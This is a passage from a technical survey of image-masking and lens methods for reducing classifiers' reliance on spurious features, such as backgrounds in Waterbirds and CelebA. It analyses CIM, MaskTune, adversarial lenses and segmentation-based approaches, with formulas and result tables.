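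Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose MS-SSIM because it responds to features that people notice, unlike a pixel-by-pixel distance. But its formulas limit what a mask can learn from it. If the mask dims a whole window by the same factor, the mean, the standard deviation and the covariance all shrink by that factor, which cancels out of the structure term. Except near the mask's edges, the mask therefore changes the score mostly by adjusting brightness and contrast. For example, if the anchor's window has a mean brightness of 0.6 and the other image's window 0.3, the luminance term is 0.8. A mask weight of 0.5 raises it to 1, regardless of what the two windows show.

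MS-SSIM also depends on position. It scores two ducks in different corners of their photographs as barely similar, because it compares each duck with whatever is in the same place in the other photograph. Two stretches of open water are likely to match better in brightness and contrast, since they fill much of the frame.

### The sign of the triplet loss

The loss formula, as printed, does the opposite of what the paper describes. MS-SSIM is higher for more similar images, so minimising the printed loss makes the masked anchor less similar to the image of its own class and more similar to the image of the other class.

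MS may stand for a distance in this formula, such as 1 minus MS-SSIM, which would make the sign correct. The paper supports this reading by also defining a contrastive baseline with a loss of the same form that does use distances. However, the paper's formula for another variant of CIM uses inner products, which also increase with similarity, and has the same apparent error. The appendix doesn't settle the question, and the conference slides of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't link to any code that could, so it remains unclear which sign produced the published results.

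The weight $\lambda$ is also surprisingly small. The researchers tried values from 1 down to 0.00001. They used 0.0001 for CIM on Waterbirds, and the smallest value, 0.00001, on Colored MNIST and for CIM without other additions on CelebA. MS-SSIM scores normally lie between 0 and 1, so with a weight of 0.0001 the triplet term can differ between two masks by at most about 0.0002. On Waterbirds, the classification loss is about 0.17 nats lower for a mask that shows the bird than for one that shows the background, a difference hundreds of times larger (assuming that the code averages both losses per image). The triplet term could still matter once the predictor has memorised the training pictures, because the classification loss then differs little between masks.

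### Whether what the classes share is spurious

The paper's rationale is that features shared within a class are probably relevant, while "shared information from competing classes" indicates spurious correlations. A short calculation, which is not a published finding, suggests that this reasoning is backwards.

Suppose there are two classes and a fraction $p$ of each class stands on its matching background. A random image of the same class has the same background as the anchor if both match or if both are exceptions. An image of the other class has the same background if exactly one of the two is an exception:

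$$P(\text{shared}\mid\text{same class})=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad P(\text{shared}\mid\text{other class})=2p(1-p)$$

With 95% matching backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, these probabilities are 90.5% and 9.5%. Keeping the background therefore usually makes the anchor look more like its own class than the other one. A triplet loss that works as the text describes would reward keeping the lake, as if it were relevant. The comparison favours removing the background only when the anchor is an exception, such as a waterbird on land. The chance of a shared background is then 5% within the class and 95% across classes, but only one anchor in twenty is an exception.

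The same difficulty arises with any shortcut. A spurious feature helps a classifier predict the label because it is more common in one class than in the others, so comparisons with random images tend to mark it as relevant. The comparisons can identify irrelevant features that are equally common in every class, but a classifier is unlikely to rely on those anyway, because they can't predict the label.

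In principle, the loss should still favour the bird over the background, because a same-class image always shows the same type of bird and an other-class image never does. That is a difference of 100 percentage points, compared with 81 for the background. But the loss would need a similarity measure that treats a duck and an albatross as the same type, and MS-SSIM only compares brightness and texture at matching positions.

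On CelebA, the calculation gives a milder result. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) lists 22,880 women and 1,387 men with blond hair, and 71,629 women and 66,874 men without it. On average, a blond anchor has the same gender as 89.2% of the images in its own class and 51.5% of those in the other class, so the comparison again marks gender as relevant. For an anchor without blond hair, the figures are close to neutral, at 50.1% and 51.5%. About 85% of the training images are in the non-blond class.

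### Results on five benchmarks

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested CIM alone and together with the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which penalises information about the image in the classifier's final features. VIB uses no mask, so it also serves as a competing method. The table gives accuracy in percent, with worst-group accuracy for CelebA and Waterbirds. The ImageNet-9 row instead gives the background gap in percentage points (lower is better).

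| Benchmark | ERM figure cited from earlier work | Own baseline | VIB | CIM | CIM + VIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | – | 54.87 | 56.82 | 65.27 | 65.83 |
| ImageNet-9 background gap | 14.3 | – | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| VLCS average | – | 75.83 | 76.41 | 77.25 | 77.58 |
| CelebA | 41.10 | 70.31 | 78.13 | 81.25 | 83.59 |
| Waterbirds | 60.00 | 62.19 | 75.31 | 73.35 | 77.23 |

On Colored MNIST, the predictor was a small network with three fully connected layers. CIM with VIB improved on ERM by 26.67 points when 0.5% of the training digits had the opposite colour, by 10.84 points at 1% and by 4.55 points at 2%, so it helped most when the training data contained the fewest counterexamples. The paper doesn't specify which of these settings the table's figures come from, but VIB alone adds only about two points in the table, so most of the improvement must come from CIM.

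On ImageNet-9, CIM with VIB narrowed the background gap from 14.3 to 8.0 points. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 75.6% to 82.2%, while accuracy on matching backgrounds stayed about the same (89.9% and 90.2%). But VIB alone narrowed the gap to 9.4 points. The CIM paper doesn't say whether its networks started from weights trained on all of ImageNet. If they did, that could explain much of the improvement, since Xiao and colleagues found a gap of 6.0 points for such a network.

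VLCS tests a broader change than a new background. It combines pictures of five kinds of object from four collections: PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech and Sun. The standard test is to train on three collections and measure accuracy on the fourth, which may differ in everything from choice of subject to style of photography. CIM with VIB averaged 77.58%, 1.79 points above the best earlier method that the paper lists. The paper's own baseline, a plain ResNet-18, averaged 75.83%, about the same as the earlier method's 75.79%, so the masks and VIB together added 1.75 points.

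The choice of baseline matters most on CelebA. The paper reports an improvement of 42.49 points over ERM, using the 41.10% published by Sagawa and colleagues. The researchers' own ERM baseline reached 70.31%, which reduces the improvement to 13.28 points. The 29-point gap between the baselines presumably comes from differences in the training setup, but the paper doesn't explain it. On Waterbirds the baselines are closer, and the improvement is 17.23 points over the published figure and 15.04 over the researchers' own.

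Used alone on Waterbirds, CIM did worse than VIB, at 73.35% against 75.31%. It also lowered average accuracy from 96.42% to 89.78%, while VIB lowered it only to 95.39%.

### How much the comparison contributes

Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the triplet loss and leaves a soft mask that trains on the classification loss alone. The researchers did this on Waterbirds, without VIB, and also tried each half of the triplet loss separately:

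| Training signal for the mask | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) |
|---|---|
| No mask | 62.19 |
| Classification loss only | 68.28 |
| With the other-class image only | 69.29 |
| With the same-class image only | 72.81 |
| With both images | 73.35 |

The mask adds 6.09 points without any image comparison, and the full triplet loss adds another 5.07. Nearly all of the second gain comes from the same-class image. The other-class image, meant to identify the spurious features, adds 1.01 points by itself and 0.54 when the same-class image is also used.

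The triplet loss contributes less in a second set of ablations, where the mask without it scores 75.31% on Waterbirds, compared with 68.28% in the first set. The row labelled CIM in the second set repeats the results for CIM with VIB, so the other rows probably include VIB as well, though the paper doesn't say so. If they do, VIB adds 7.8 points on CelebA, the mask adds another 4.7 and the triplet loss adds 0.8. On Waterbirds, VIB adds 13.1 points, the mask adds nothing and the triplet loss adds 1.9.

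The last improvement on CelebA may come from a single photograph. All four scores in that breakdown (70.31, 78.13, 82.81 and 83.59) are multiples of 1/128 after rounding, which suggests that the researchers measured worst-group accuracy on 128 portraits. If so, the triplet loss raised the number of correct answers from 106 to 107. The paper gives no spread between runs for CelebA or Waterbirds.

The same ablations cover several alternatives to the triplet loss. Drawing three other-class images per anchor lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 70.62%, and drawing three same-class images gave 76.71%. Replacing MS-SSIM with a plain pixel distance gave 69.69%. The researchers also tried multiplying each picture by a Grad-CAM heatmap from a trained classifier and training a new classifier on the result, which gave 67.19%. They found that these heatmaps sometimes hid relevant parts of the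 object. (Asgari Taghanaki and a different group of co-authors later used heatmaps the other way round in MaskTune, which hides the highlighted regions.)

If the calculation above is right and the loss works as the text describes, the triplet loss should have made the mask keep more of the background. But accuracy rose, and the example masks for Colored MNIST put less weight on the background with the triplet loss than without it. This could be because the code uses the printed sign. Minimising the printed loss penalises similarity between the masked anchor and its own class, so it would push the mask to hide a shared background, while the classification loss would keep enough of the image to recognise the label. The triplet loss might also act as a mild regulariser, or the 5.07-point gain might be partly chance. Training CIM once with each sign would separate the first explanation from the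 others, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

The researchers' contrastive baseline is easier to interpret because its sign is unambiguous. It samples same-class and other-class images in the same way, but compares the classifier's internal features and uses no mask. It raised worst-group accuracy only from 62.19% to 64.10% on Waterbirds and lowered it from 70.31% to 68.80% on CelebA, which is roughly what the calculation predicts for random comparisons.

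### Choosing which images to compare

CIM seems to have no published independent replication, and later papers often don't rerun older methods. For example, *SAGE* (2026), which generates additional training images, takes its baseline results for Waterbirds and CelebA from the original papers. Several later methods also compare images, but choose them more carefully.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) first trains an ordinary classifier and uses its mistakes to guess which images share a shortcut. A classifier that relies on the background will label a waterbird on land as a landbird. For each anchor, the method therefore selects same-class images that received a different prediction and other-class images that received the same one. If the predictions followed the background perfectly, the share of same-class images with the anchor's background would fall from 90.5%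 to 0%, and the share of other-class images with it would rise from 9.5% to 100%. A second network then learns internal representations that are similar for the anchor and the same-class images but different for the other-class images.

This works only if the first classifier makes mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues regularise it. The ResNet-50 that memorised all 56 waterbirds on land would have given no useful signal. When the correlation is 100%, the training set contains no exceptions for the method to find.

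Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method that didn't use group labels in training. Performance fell when Zhang and colleagues tried other ways of choosing which images to compare. Their method doesn't use a mask, so the results support comparing carefully chosen images as a training signal but don't show that this would produce good masks.

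They also prove a bound on the difference between worst-group loss and average loss within a class. It has two parts. One grows with the *alignment loss*, the average distance between the representations of same-class images with different spurious features. The other depends on the number of training images $n_g$ in each group:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

Here $C$ is the largest possible loss, $k$ is the number of groups in the class, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with two groups and 95% probability, this second part is about 73% of the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore guarantees little for Waterbirds, even with perfect alignment.

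*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) takes a similar approach but uses clusters of internal representations instead of predictions. The positive examples are images of the anchor's class from a different cluster, and the negative examples are images of any class from the anchor's own cluster.

*Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the method closest to a learned mask. It makes the same objection to random comparisons, that common features in a biased dataset "inevitably include bias features". It therefore compares an image that follows the shortcut with one of the same class that doesn't. For example, an aeroplane in the sky and an aeroplane on a runway have the wings and body in common, but not the sky.

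To find such pairs without labels for the shortcut, Park and colleagues briefly train several classifiers, which tend to learn the shortcut first, and collect the images that most of them misclassify. They then discard any image whose loss falls as a deliberately biased classifier continues to train, since a falling loss suggests that the image follows the shortcut. On a dataset of faces where 1% of the images contradicted the shortcut, 95.63% of the images with falling losses did follow it.

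The method compares the images on a grid of features inside the network. For each cell in one image, it finds the most similar cell anywhere in the other, so two aeroplanes don't need to be in the same position, as they would with MS-SSIM. High similarity isn't enough, because both pictures might also contain trees. Park and colleagues therefore multiply the similarity by a second score, which is high when a heatmap shows that the matching cell helped to classify the runway picture but the network makes less use of the corresponding cell in the sky picture.

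The resulting weights are never below 1, so they amplify the wings without hiding the sky. They also apply only during training, so the network classifies the whole image at test time. A CIM mask gives a stronger guarantee at test time, at least for the pixels it sets to zero.

More recent work uses comparisons for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) trains a masking network on collections of images sorted by background. The network cuts an object out of one image and pastes it onto a background from another collection, and also learns to return an empty mask for images without an object. *MagicSeg* (2026) pairs an image with a similar one that lacks the object, and trains an image encoder to represent the two differently. The object is the main difference the encoder can learn from, so the image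 without it is a much better negative example than a random image of another class.

Both papers aim at accurate outlines, and neither result shows how well a classifier behind such a mask would resist shortcuts. *MorphGen* (2025) does use comparisons to make a classifier more robust when detecting cancer in tissue images from different laboratories. It trains the classifier to represent each image similarly to an outline of the cell nuclei in it. However, a segmentation mask supplies the outline in advance, so the comparison trains the classifier's features and not the mask.

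## Masks trained to remove what the classifier finds easiest

The methods above look for relevant pixels and keep them. The opposite strategy is to find the cue that the classifier currently relies on most, remove it, and train the classifier on what remains. The classifier's own behaviour determines what to remove, so the experimenters don't need outlines, group labels or comparison images. But the strategy assumes that the easiest cue is the shortcut. If the easiest cue is actually the core feature, the strategy removes the evidence that the classifier should use.

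### The lens network

*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) applies this strategy to self-supervised learning, where a network trains on labels that a program generates from the images. In the *Rotation* task, the program turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. Ideally, the network learns to recognise objects to tell which way up they are. But the lettering of a watermark also reveals the angle, and a network that relies on watermarks learns little about objects.

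Their *lens* is a second network that edits each image before the predictor receives it. A mask multiplies the pixels, whereas the lens adds a change $e_\phi(x)$ to them:

$$x'=x+e_\phi(x)$$

The predictor learns to lower the task loss on the edited images, while the lens learns to raise it. Without a restriction the lens could simply wipe out the picture, so its own loss includes a reconstruction penalty:

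$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i-x'_i\rVert_2^2$$

The adversarial term has two variants:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}^{\text{full}}=-\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x'_i),y_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}^{\text{least likely}}=\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x'_i),y_i^{\text{LL}})$$

The *full* variant is the negative of the task loss and works for any task. The *least likely* variant, which works only for classification, pushes the predictor towards $y_i^{\text{LL}}$, the class to which the predictor assigns the lowest probability for the edited image.

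Both variants reward the lens more for misleading the predictor than for removing information. If the lens hides everything that reveals the angle, the predictor can only guess among four options, at a loss of $\ln 4\approx1.39$ nats. An edit that misleads it into giving the right angle a probability of 1% raises the loss to 4.6 nats. The reconstruction penalty limits such edits, and the predictor keeps adapting to them.

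The weight $\lambda$ determines how much of the image the lens can change. In one example, a lens trained for Rotation altered a dog's eyes and nose at $\lambda=2560$, and its legs as well at $\lambda=320$. The best value depends on the task, so Minderer and colleagues tried five values for each task and reported the accuracy for the best one. The penalty is the squared change summed over pixels, so removing thin colour fringes at the edges of objects adds much less to it than removing a colour shift across the whole picture.

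They first tested the lens on shortcuts they had planted in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained some networks on Rotation using pictures with a small arrow showing the orientation, and others using pictures with shifted colour channels. They then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to its features to recognise the ten classes. Accuracy was 81.8% without a planted shortcut. The arrow reduced it to 17.8%, and the lens raised it to 76.8%. For the colour shift, accuracy was 19.3% without the lens and 73.5% with it.

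The gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a logistic regression at recognising objects (ImageNet) or scenes (Places205) after pretraining on ImageNet. Besides Rotation, the pretraining tasks were matching altered copies of a picture (Exemplar), predicting the relative position of two patches, and putting nine shuffled patches back in order (Jigsaw).

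| Pretraining task | ImageNet, no lens | ImageNet, lens | Places205, no lens | Places205, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6 | 48.6 | 39.2 | 40.6 |
| Exemplar | 43.7 | 46.1 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Relative position | 40.2 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Jigsaw | 37.2 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 40.9 |

Some of this improvement may come from adversarial training in general. Minderer and colleagues also trained the networks on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. On ImageNet, this training produced between 41% and 93% of the lens's gain, depending on the task. On Places205, it lowered accuracy on two of the four tasks, while the lens raised accuracy on all four.

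The lens didn't improve ImageNet accuracy for SimCLR, a stronger self-supervised method, at any value of $\lambda$. Its edits mostly blurred the pictures and reduced their colour, much like the random alterations SimCLR already applies. The lens did raise SimCLR's mean score on 19 other tasks from 48.8 to 51.5.

### Small shortcuts in labelled images

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, used a lens in supervised classification. They split it into two U-Nets, convolutional networks that output an image of the same size as the input. One produces a soft map $A$ that marks where the shortcut is, and the other produces replacement pixels $R$:

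$$x'=A\odot R+(1-A)\odot x$$

In the terms used here, $1-A$ is the mask, and $R$ fills in whatever the mask removes. The penalty depends on the average value of $A$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{repr}}=\max(\rho,\bar A)-\rho$$

The lens can replace a fraction $\rho$ of the image without penalty. At the paper's usual penalty weight of 15, each further percentage point adds 0.15 to the lens's loss. The lens is also trained to raise the classification loss, since the paper's diagram specifies inverted gradients for it. The printed total loss omits this inversion and adds the classification loss to the penalty, which would train the lens to help the classifier.

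Müller and colleagues added a coloured dot to each CIFAR-10 picture, and either its colour or its position indicated the class. They also took ImageNet pictures of geese and pelicans, converted them to greyscale and added a logo or a text watermark. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test pictures, with 95% confidence intervals from three runs.

| Dataset | Shortcut in training | Without lens | With lens |
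|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1 ± 2.4 | 76.7 ± 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot colour | 28.5 ± 0.9 | 70.5 ± 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot position | 41.9 ± 7.0 | 69.0 ± 3.2 |
| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 76.1 ± 2.8 |
| Geese and pelicans | Logo | 51.9 ± 2.0 | 74.1 ± 9.0 |
| Geese and pelicans | Watermark | 52.4 ± 1.4 | 61.0 ± 5.2 |

The lens recovered about 82% of the accuracy lost to the logo, but only 32% of that lost to the watermark, which stretched across the whole picture. Müller and colleagues conclude that the lens does no harm when there is no shortcut. The CIFAR-10 result supports this, but accuracy on geese and pelicans fell by 2.8 points. The confidence intervals overlap, but with only three runs, a real loss of that size remains possible.

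The method also needs a good estimate of the shortcut's size. For the dot whose position revealed the class, the best $\rho$ was about 2.5%, roughly the area of the dot, and accuracy fell when $\rho$ was much larger. The researchers found this value using clean validation pictures, which people usually don't have when the shortcut is unknown.

Müller and colleagues had no clean pictures for their one real dataset, chest X-rays labelled healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia. For this dataset, they set $\rho$ to 0.25% and examined Grad-CAM heatmaps. The heatmaps mostly highlighted text in the corners without the lens, and more of the lungs with it. That is encouraging, but AIM's results on Waterbirds showed that heatmaps and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Müller and colleagues leave image backgrounds to future work, so their results don't show whether a lens would help with a background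 like the lake.

### MaskTune

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) uses only one network, the classifier, and first trains it in the ordinary way. For each training picture, it then computes a heatmap with xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, to estimate how much each region contributed to the predicted class. It sets the most important pixels to zero and fine-tunes the classifier on the masked pictures for one epoch at a low learning rate. At test time, the classifier receives whole pictures.

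The mask covers every location where the heatmap exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations. The researchers found that lower thresholds removed too much of the picture and that three standard deviations removed very little. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fifth of any set of values can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so this mask can't cover a lake that fills most of the picture. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024), which reran MaskTune, selected the mean itself as the threshold for Waterbirds and higher thresholds for its other tasks.

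In the MNIST experiment, a blue square appears in the corner of 99% of the digits 0–4 and 1% of the digits 5–9. The test set reverses this, with a square on every high digit and none on the low ones. MaskTune scored 98.3%, while masking random windows gave 59.1%. One round of masking wasn't enough when the researchers planted two coloured patches.

On CelebA, the ordinary classifier's heatmaps highlight facial features, so masking them leaves the hair. MaskTune's worst-group accuracy was 78.0 ± 1.2%, compared with 47.2% for the ERM baseline and 55.0% for the best other method that used no group labels at all. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. CIM's worst-group accuracy of 81.3% isn't directly comparable because CIM is listed among the methods that used group labels to choose the final model.

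The Waterbirds result comes from a corrected version of the dataset. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some backgrounds already contained other birds and that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird". *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) traces the labelling errors to three species. On the corrected data, worst-group accuracy was 80.8 ± 1.3% for ERM and 86.4 ± 1.9% for MaskTune, a gain of 5.6 points. Comparing MaskTune with Sagawa and colleagues' original 60.0% would inflate the gain to 26.4 points.

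On ImageNet-9, MaskTune scored 91.1% on matching backgrounds and 78.6% on random ones, a gap of 12.5 points. The paper's baseline, Xiao and colleagues' network, has a gap of 14.2 points, but it was trained only on the nine classes, while MaskTune started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The paper doesn't report the pretrained network's accuracy before masking, so the contribution of the masks is unknown.

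### Abstaining when the cues disagree

MaskTune produces two classifiers, one before masking and one after. If they rely on different cues, disagreement between them may indicate that a correlation from the training data no longer holds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities that the two classifiers give to a class, and the system abstains if the product is below a threshold. They choose the threshold on validation data so that the system classifies a set share of the inputs. For example, if both classifiers give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81, but if the second gives it only 0.2, the product is 0.18.

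For linear regression, they prove when the two models agree. Let $s$ be the masked feature, $z$ the remaining features, and $\beta$ the smallest set of weights that predicts $s$ from $z$ in the training data. Assuming that there are enough features to fit the training data exactly, the models make the same prediction on a new example only if

$$s=\beta^\top z$$

In other words, they agree only when the masked feature has the same relationship to the others as it had in training.

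The experiments used CIFAR-10, house numbers, and pictures of cats and dogs, none with a planted shortcut. When classifying about 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, MaskTune had an error rate of 6.5%, compared with 7.0% for the best competing method. At 90%, both had error rates of 4.7%. These results show that the two classifiers together give a usable measure of confidence, but the experiments didn't test whether the system abstains when a shortcut fails.

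### What replaces the removed pixels

Setting pixels to zero works unusually well on MNIST because the background is already black, so the blue square disappears. In a photograph, zeroing the pixels leaves a black patch, which still reveals the label if the position of the removed dot indicated the class. The lens of Müller and colleagues avoided this by painting an approximate background over such dots. If only the colour indicated the class, the lens recoloured the dot in place.

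Filling doesn't require a learned network. *Autoencoder Based Approach for the Mitigation of Spurious Correlations* (Srinivasan and Seemakurthy, 2024) worked with a detector that mistook sunlit patches of a field for heads of wheat. The method selected bright pixels with a fixed threshold, filled them in from their surroundings, and combined the detections from the original and filled pictures. Accuracy rose only from 0.580 to 0.582, or to 0.588 with a third version of each picture from an autoencoder trained to reduce glare.

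*Inference Dynamics* proposes Evidence Reset, which hides the network's internal features at the cue's location and uses a small module to reconstruct them from the surrounding features. The module is trained to reproduce the features that the same classifier computes for a matching picture without the cue. At test time, it still needs a mask showing where the cue is, so someone has to identify the shortcut first.

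### When the easiest feature is spurious

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simplified model, under which a network initially learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. The spurious feature has to be at least 11% stronger than the core feature when $\alpha$ is 95%, and five times as strong when $\alpha$ is 60%. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the dataset, and checking it requires knowing which feature is spurious.

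Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested the premise on artificial data where they could set the complexity of both features. When the spurious feature was much simpler, the network learned it well before the core feature. But with functions that networks learn gradually, it learned both at the same time. In that case, two methods that use an early model's behaviour to find exceptions to a shortcut failed to identify them reliably, and worst-group accuracy didn't improve. They also found that the spurious features in the usual benchmarks are much simpler than the core ones, so success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that the premise holds elsewhere. They didn't test masks.

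One of the two methods was SPARE, from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023). *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with SPARE on UrbanCars, which combines two shortcuts. SPARE reached 22.9% or 32.3% on the worst group, depending on the optimiser, compared with 20.0% for ERM.

Even when the shortcut is easier, an adversarial lens may not keep removing it. In the example with a 95% correlation, a fully adapted predictor can reach zero loss if the lens hides the lake, but can't get below 0.199 nats if the lens hides the bird. The adversarial loss therefore favours hiding the bird in the long run. This follows from the earlier calculation and is not a published finding. The lens hides the lake only while the predictor still depends on it.

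Müller and colleagues observed a related instability. Once the lens had removed the shortcut, the classifier stopped using it, and the lens then stopped removing it. They reduced these oscillations by also giving the classifier an unedited copy of each picture, which kept the classifier relying on the shortcut. Their area limit also helps, since a lens that can freely replace only 2.5% of the picture can hide a dot but not a car.

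### When the easiest feature is the core feature

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, describe a thought experiment in which the task for the 100% version of Waterbirds changes from naming the bird to naming the background. All the pictures and numerical labels stay the same, but the background is now the core feature and the bird is spurious.

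A method that learns only from these pictures and labels will produce the same classifier for both tasks, apart from random variation. But the two tasks have opposite answers for a waterbird on land. A classifier that gets 80% of such pictures right when the task is to identify the bird gets 20% right when the task is to identify the background, so any improvement on one task is an equal loss on the other.

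With a small $\lambda$, Minderer and colleagues' lens could alter the water until it no longer revealed the label. A predictor trained only on the edited pictures would learn to predict "water" from ducks and would misclassify a woodpecker above a lake. Minderer and colleagues anticipate this problem. The dog's eyes, for example, are an easy cue for Rotation but also help to recognise dogs. For most tasks they therefore train the network on both edited and unedited pictures and give the final classifier the features of both versions.

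This safeguard keeps the water visible, which helps if the final task is to name the background. But if the task is to name the bird, it also lets the classifier use the water as a shortcut. The safeguard suits self-supervised learning because the final task has its own labels, which can show whether the removed feature was useful. In Waterbirds, the final labels correlate with the water, so they would make the shortcut look useful.

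The area limit on Müller and colleagues' lens would make it leave most of the water in place, but the lens would do more damage to a small core feature. In the X-ray experiment, the free area equalled a square with sides one-twentieth of the image's width, which might be enough to hide a small lesion. Müller and colleagues also limit the capacity of the network that locates the shortcut, so that it can find only simple features. That wouldn't protect a core feature that was both small and simple.

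MaskTune would black out the stretches of water that contributed most to the prediction. The classifier would then start to rely on ducks as well, but it would keep much of what it had learned about water because the fine-tuning is short. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that more epochs or a higher learning rate made the network forget the features it had learned first. They acknowledge that MaskTune hides the first cues "whether they are spurious or not", and expect the final model to use a mixture of spurious and non-spurious cues. The short fine-tuning therefore protects a core feature that is easy to learn, but it also leaves part of a shortcut in place.

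They also ran MaskTune on the whole of ImageNet to measure how much accuracy it loses when there is no known shortcut. Overall accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.2%. Accuracy rose for some classes, such as "crane", which went from 44% to 82%, so it must have fallen for others.

*ZIN* (2022) reaches the more general conclusion that learning only the features that remain valid elsewhere is generally impossible without extra information about the conditions under which each example arose. It calls for methods to make their assumptions explicit. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) states its own, which it calls the "strong spurious assumption". If most circles in the training data are red and most stars are purple, the network's internal representation of a purple circle should be closer to those of the stars than to those of the other circles. The method uses such misplaced examples to remove the spurious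 feature from the representation, without masking any pixels. It reports an average gain of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ERM, on datasets with known spurious correlations and one medical dataset.

Liu and colleagues instead supply the information that distinguishes their two tasks. They give the word "bird" to CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images with text, and compute which regions of the image CLIP associates with the word. They then train one classifier on the features for those regions and another on the remaining features, and use only the first classifier at test time.

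## Masks learned from human annotation or segmentation models

Outlines of the birds specify the core feature in more detail than the word "bird" does. A selector trained on outlines doesn't need the labels "waterbird" and "landbird", so the correlation between those labels and the background doesn't train it to keep the lake.

Someone has to decide what counts as relevant. This is easy for Waterbirds but harder for a robot task such as putting a shirt into a cabinet and closing the door, where the cabinet's other door may be irrelevant. Pretrained segmentation models can divide an image into objects, but they don't determine which object the label refers to.

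A mask can hide the background from the predictor at test time. Alternatively, it can be used only during training, either to create images that show the same objects on other backgrounds or as a target for the predictor's gradients or attention. A predictor trained in either of these ways then works on whole images without a mask.

### Classifying segmented objects

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, hide the background at test time without training any network for the task. Their method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), uses HQES, a segmentation network trained on about 151,000 annotated images, to divide an image into hard masks, one per object, without naming the objects. For each mask, OCCAM greys out the rest of the image, crops to the object and enlarges the crop to full size. CLIP then compares the crop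 with the class names.

This gives one prediction per object, and OCCAM has to choose among them. Rubinstein and colleagues tested two rules. If $x_m$ is the crop for mask $m$, $y$ the true label and $H$ the entropy of a prediction, which is low when the prediction favours a few classes strongly, the rules are

$$m^*_{\text{entropy}}=\arg\min_m\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}H\big[p_k(x_m)\big],\qquad m^*_{\text{label}}=\arg\max_m\;p(y\mid x_m)$$

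The entropy rule picks the crop that five CLIP models are most certain about on average. The label rule picks the crop for which CLIP gives the true label the highest probability. Nobody could use the label rule in practice, because it requires knowing the true label. Rubinstein and colleagues include it to measure how good the masks are, but their headline results also rely on it. The table gives percentage accuracy for a large CLIP model.

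| Benchmark | No mask | Entropy rule | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

On Waterbirds, the entropy rule achieves only about a quarter of the label rule's gain, and on ImageNet-9 it does worse than no mask. Human outlines gave 96.7% on Waterbirds, barely more than the label rule, so the segmentation isn't the problem. A simpler rule, which picks the crop with the most confident prediction, reduced worst-group accuracy to 78.6%.

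The weakness of the entropy rule is hard to notice on ordinary photographs. On the ImageNet validation set, both rules separated the labelled object from the other segments almost equally well, scoring 89.6% and 90.1% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. OCCAM also assumes that any segment covering at least six of eight points on the picture's edge is background and discards it, which would remove a car photographed from very close up.

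The largest gain is on ImageNet-D, where a generative model placed objects in unexpected settings, such as plates in a swimming pool. Cropping makes a small object fill the frame, so some of this gain may come from the enlargement rather than the mask. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

The choice of class names also affects CLIP's accuracy. For Waterbirds, Rubinstein and colleagues give CLIP the names of the 200 species and then group its answers into waterbirds and landbirds. Without a mask, this scores 83.6% on the worst group. *Automated Background Swapping*, described below, tests a different CLIP model with only the two class names, and it scores 31.5%. Much of this 52-point difference probably comes from the names, which would mean that they affect accuracy more than the mask does here.

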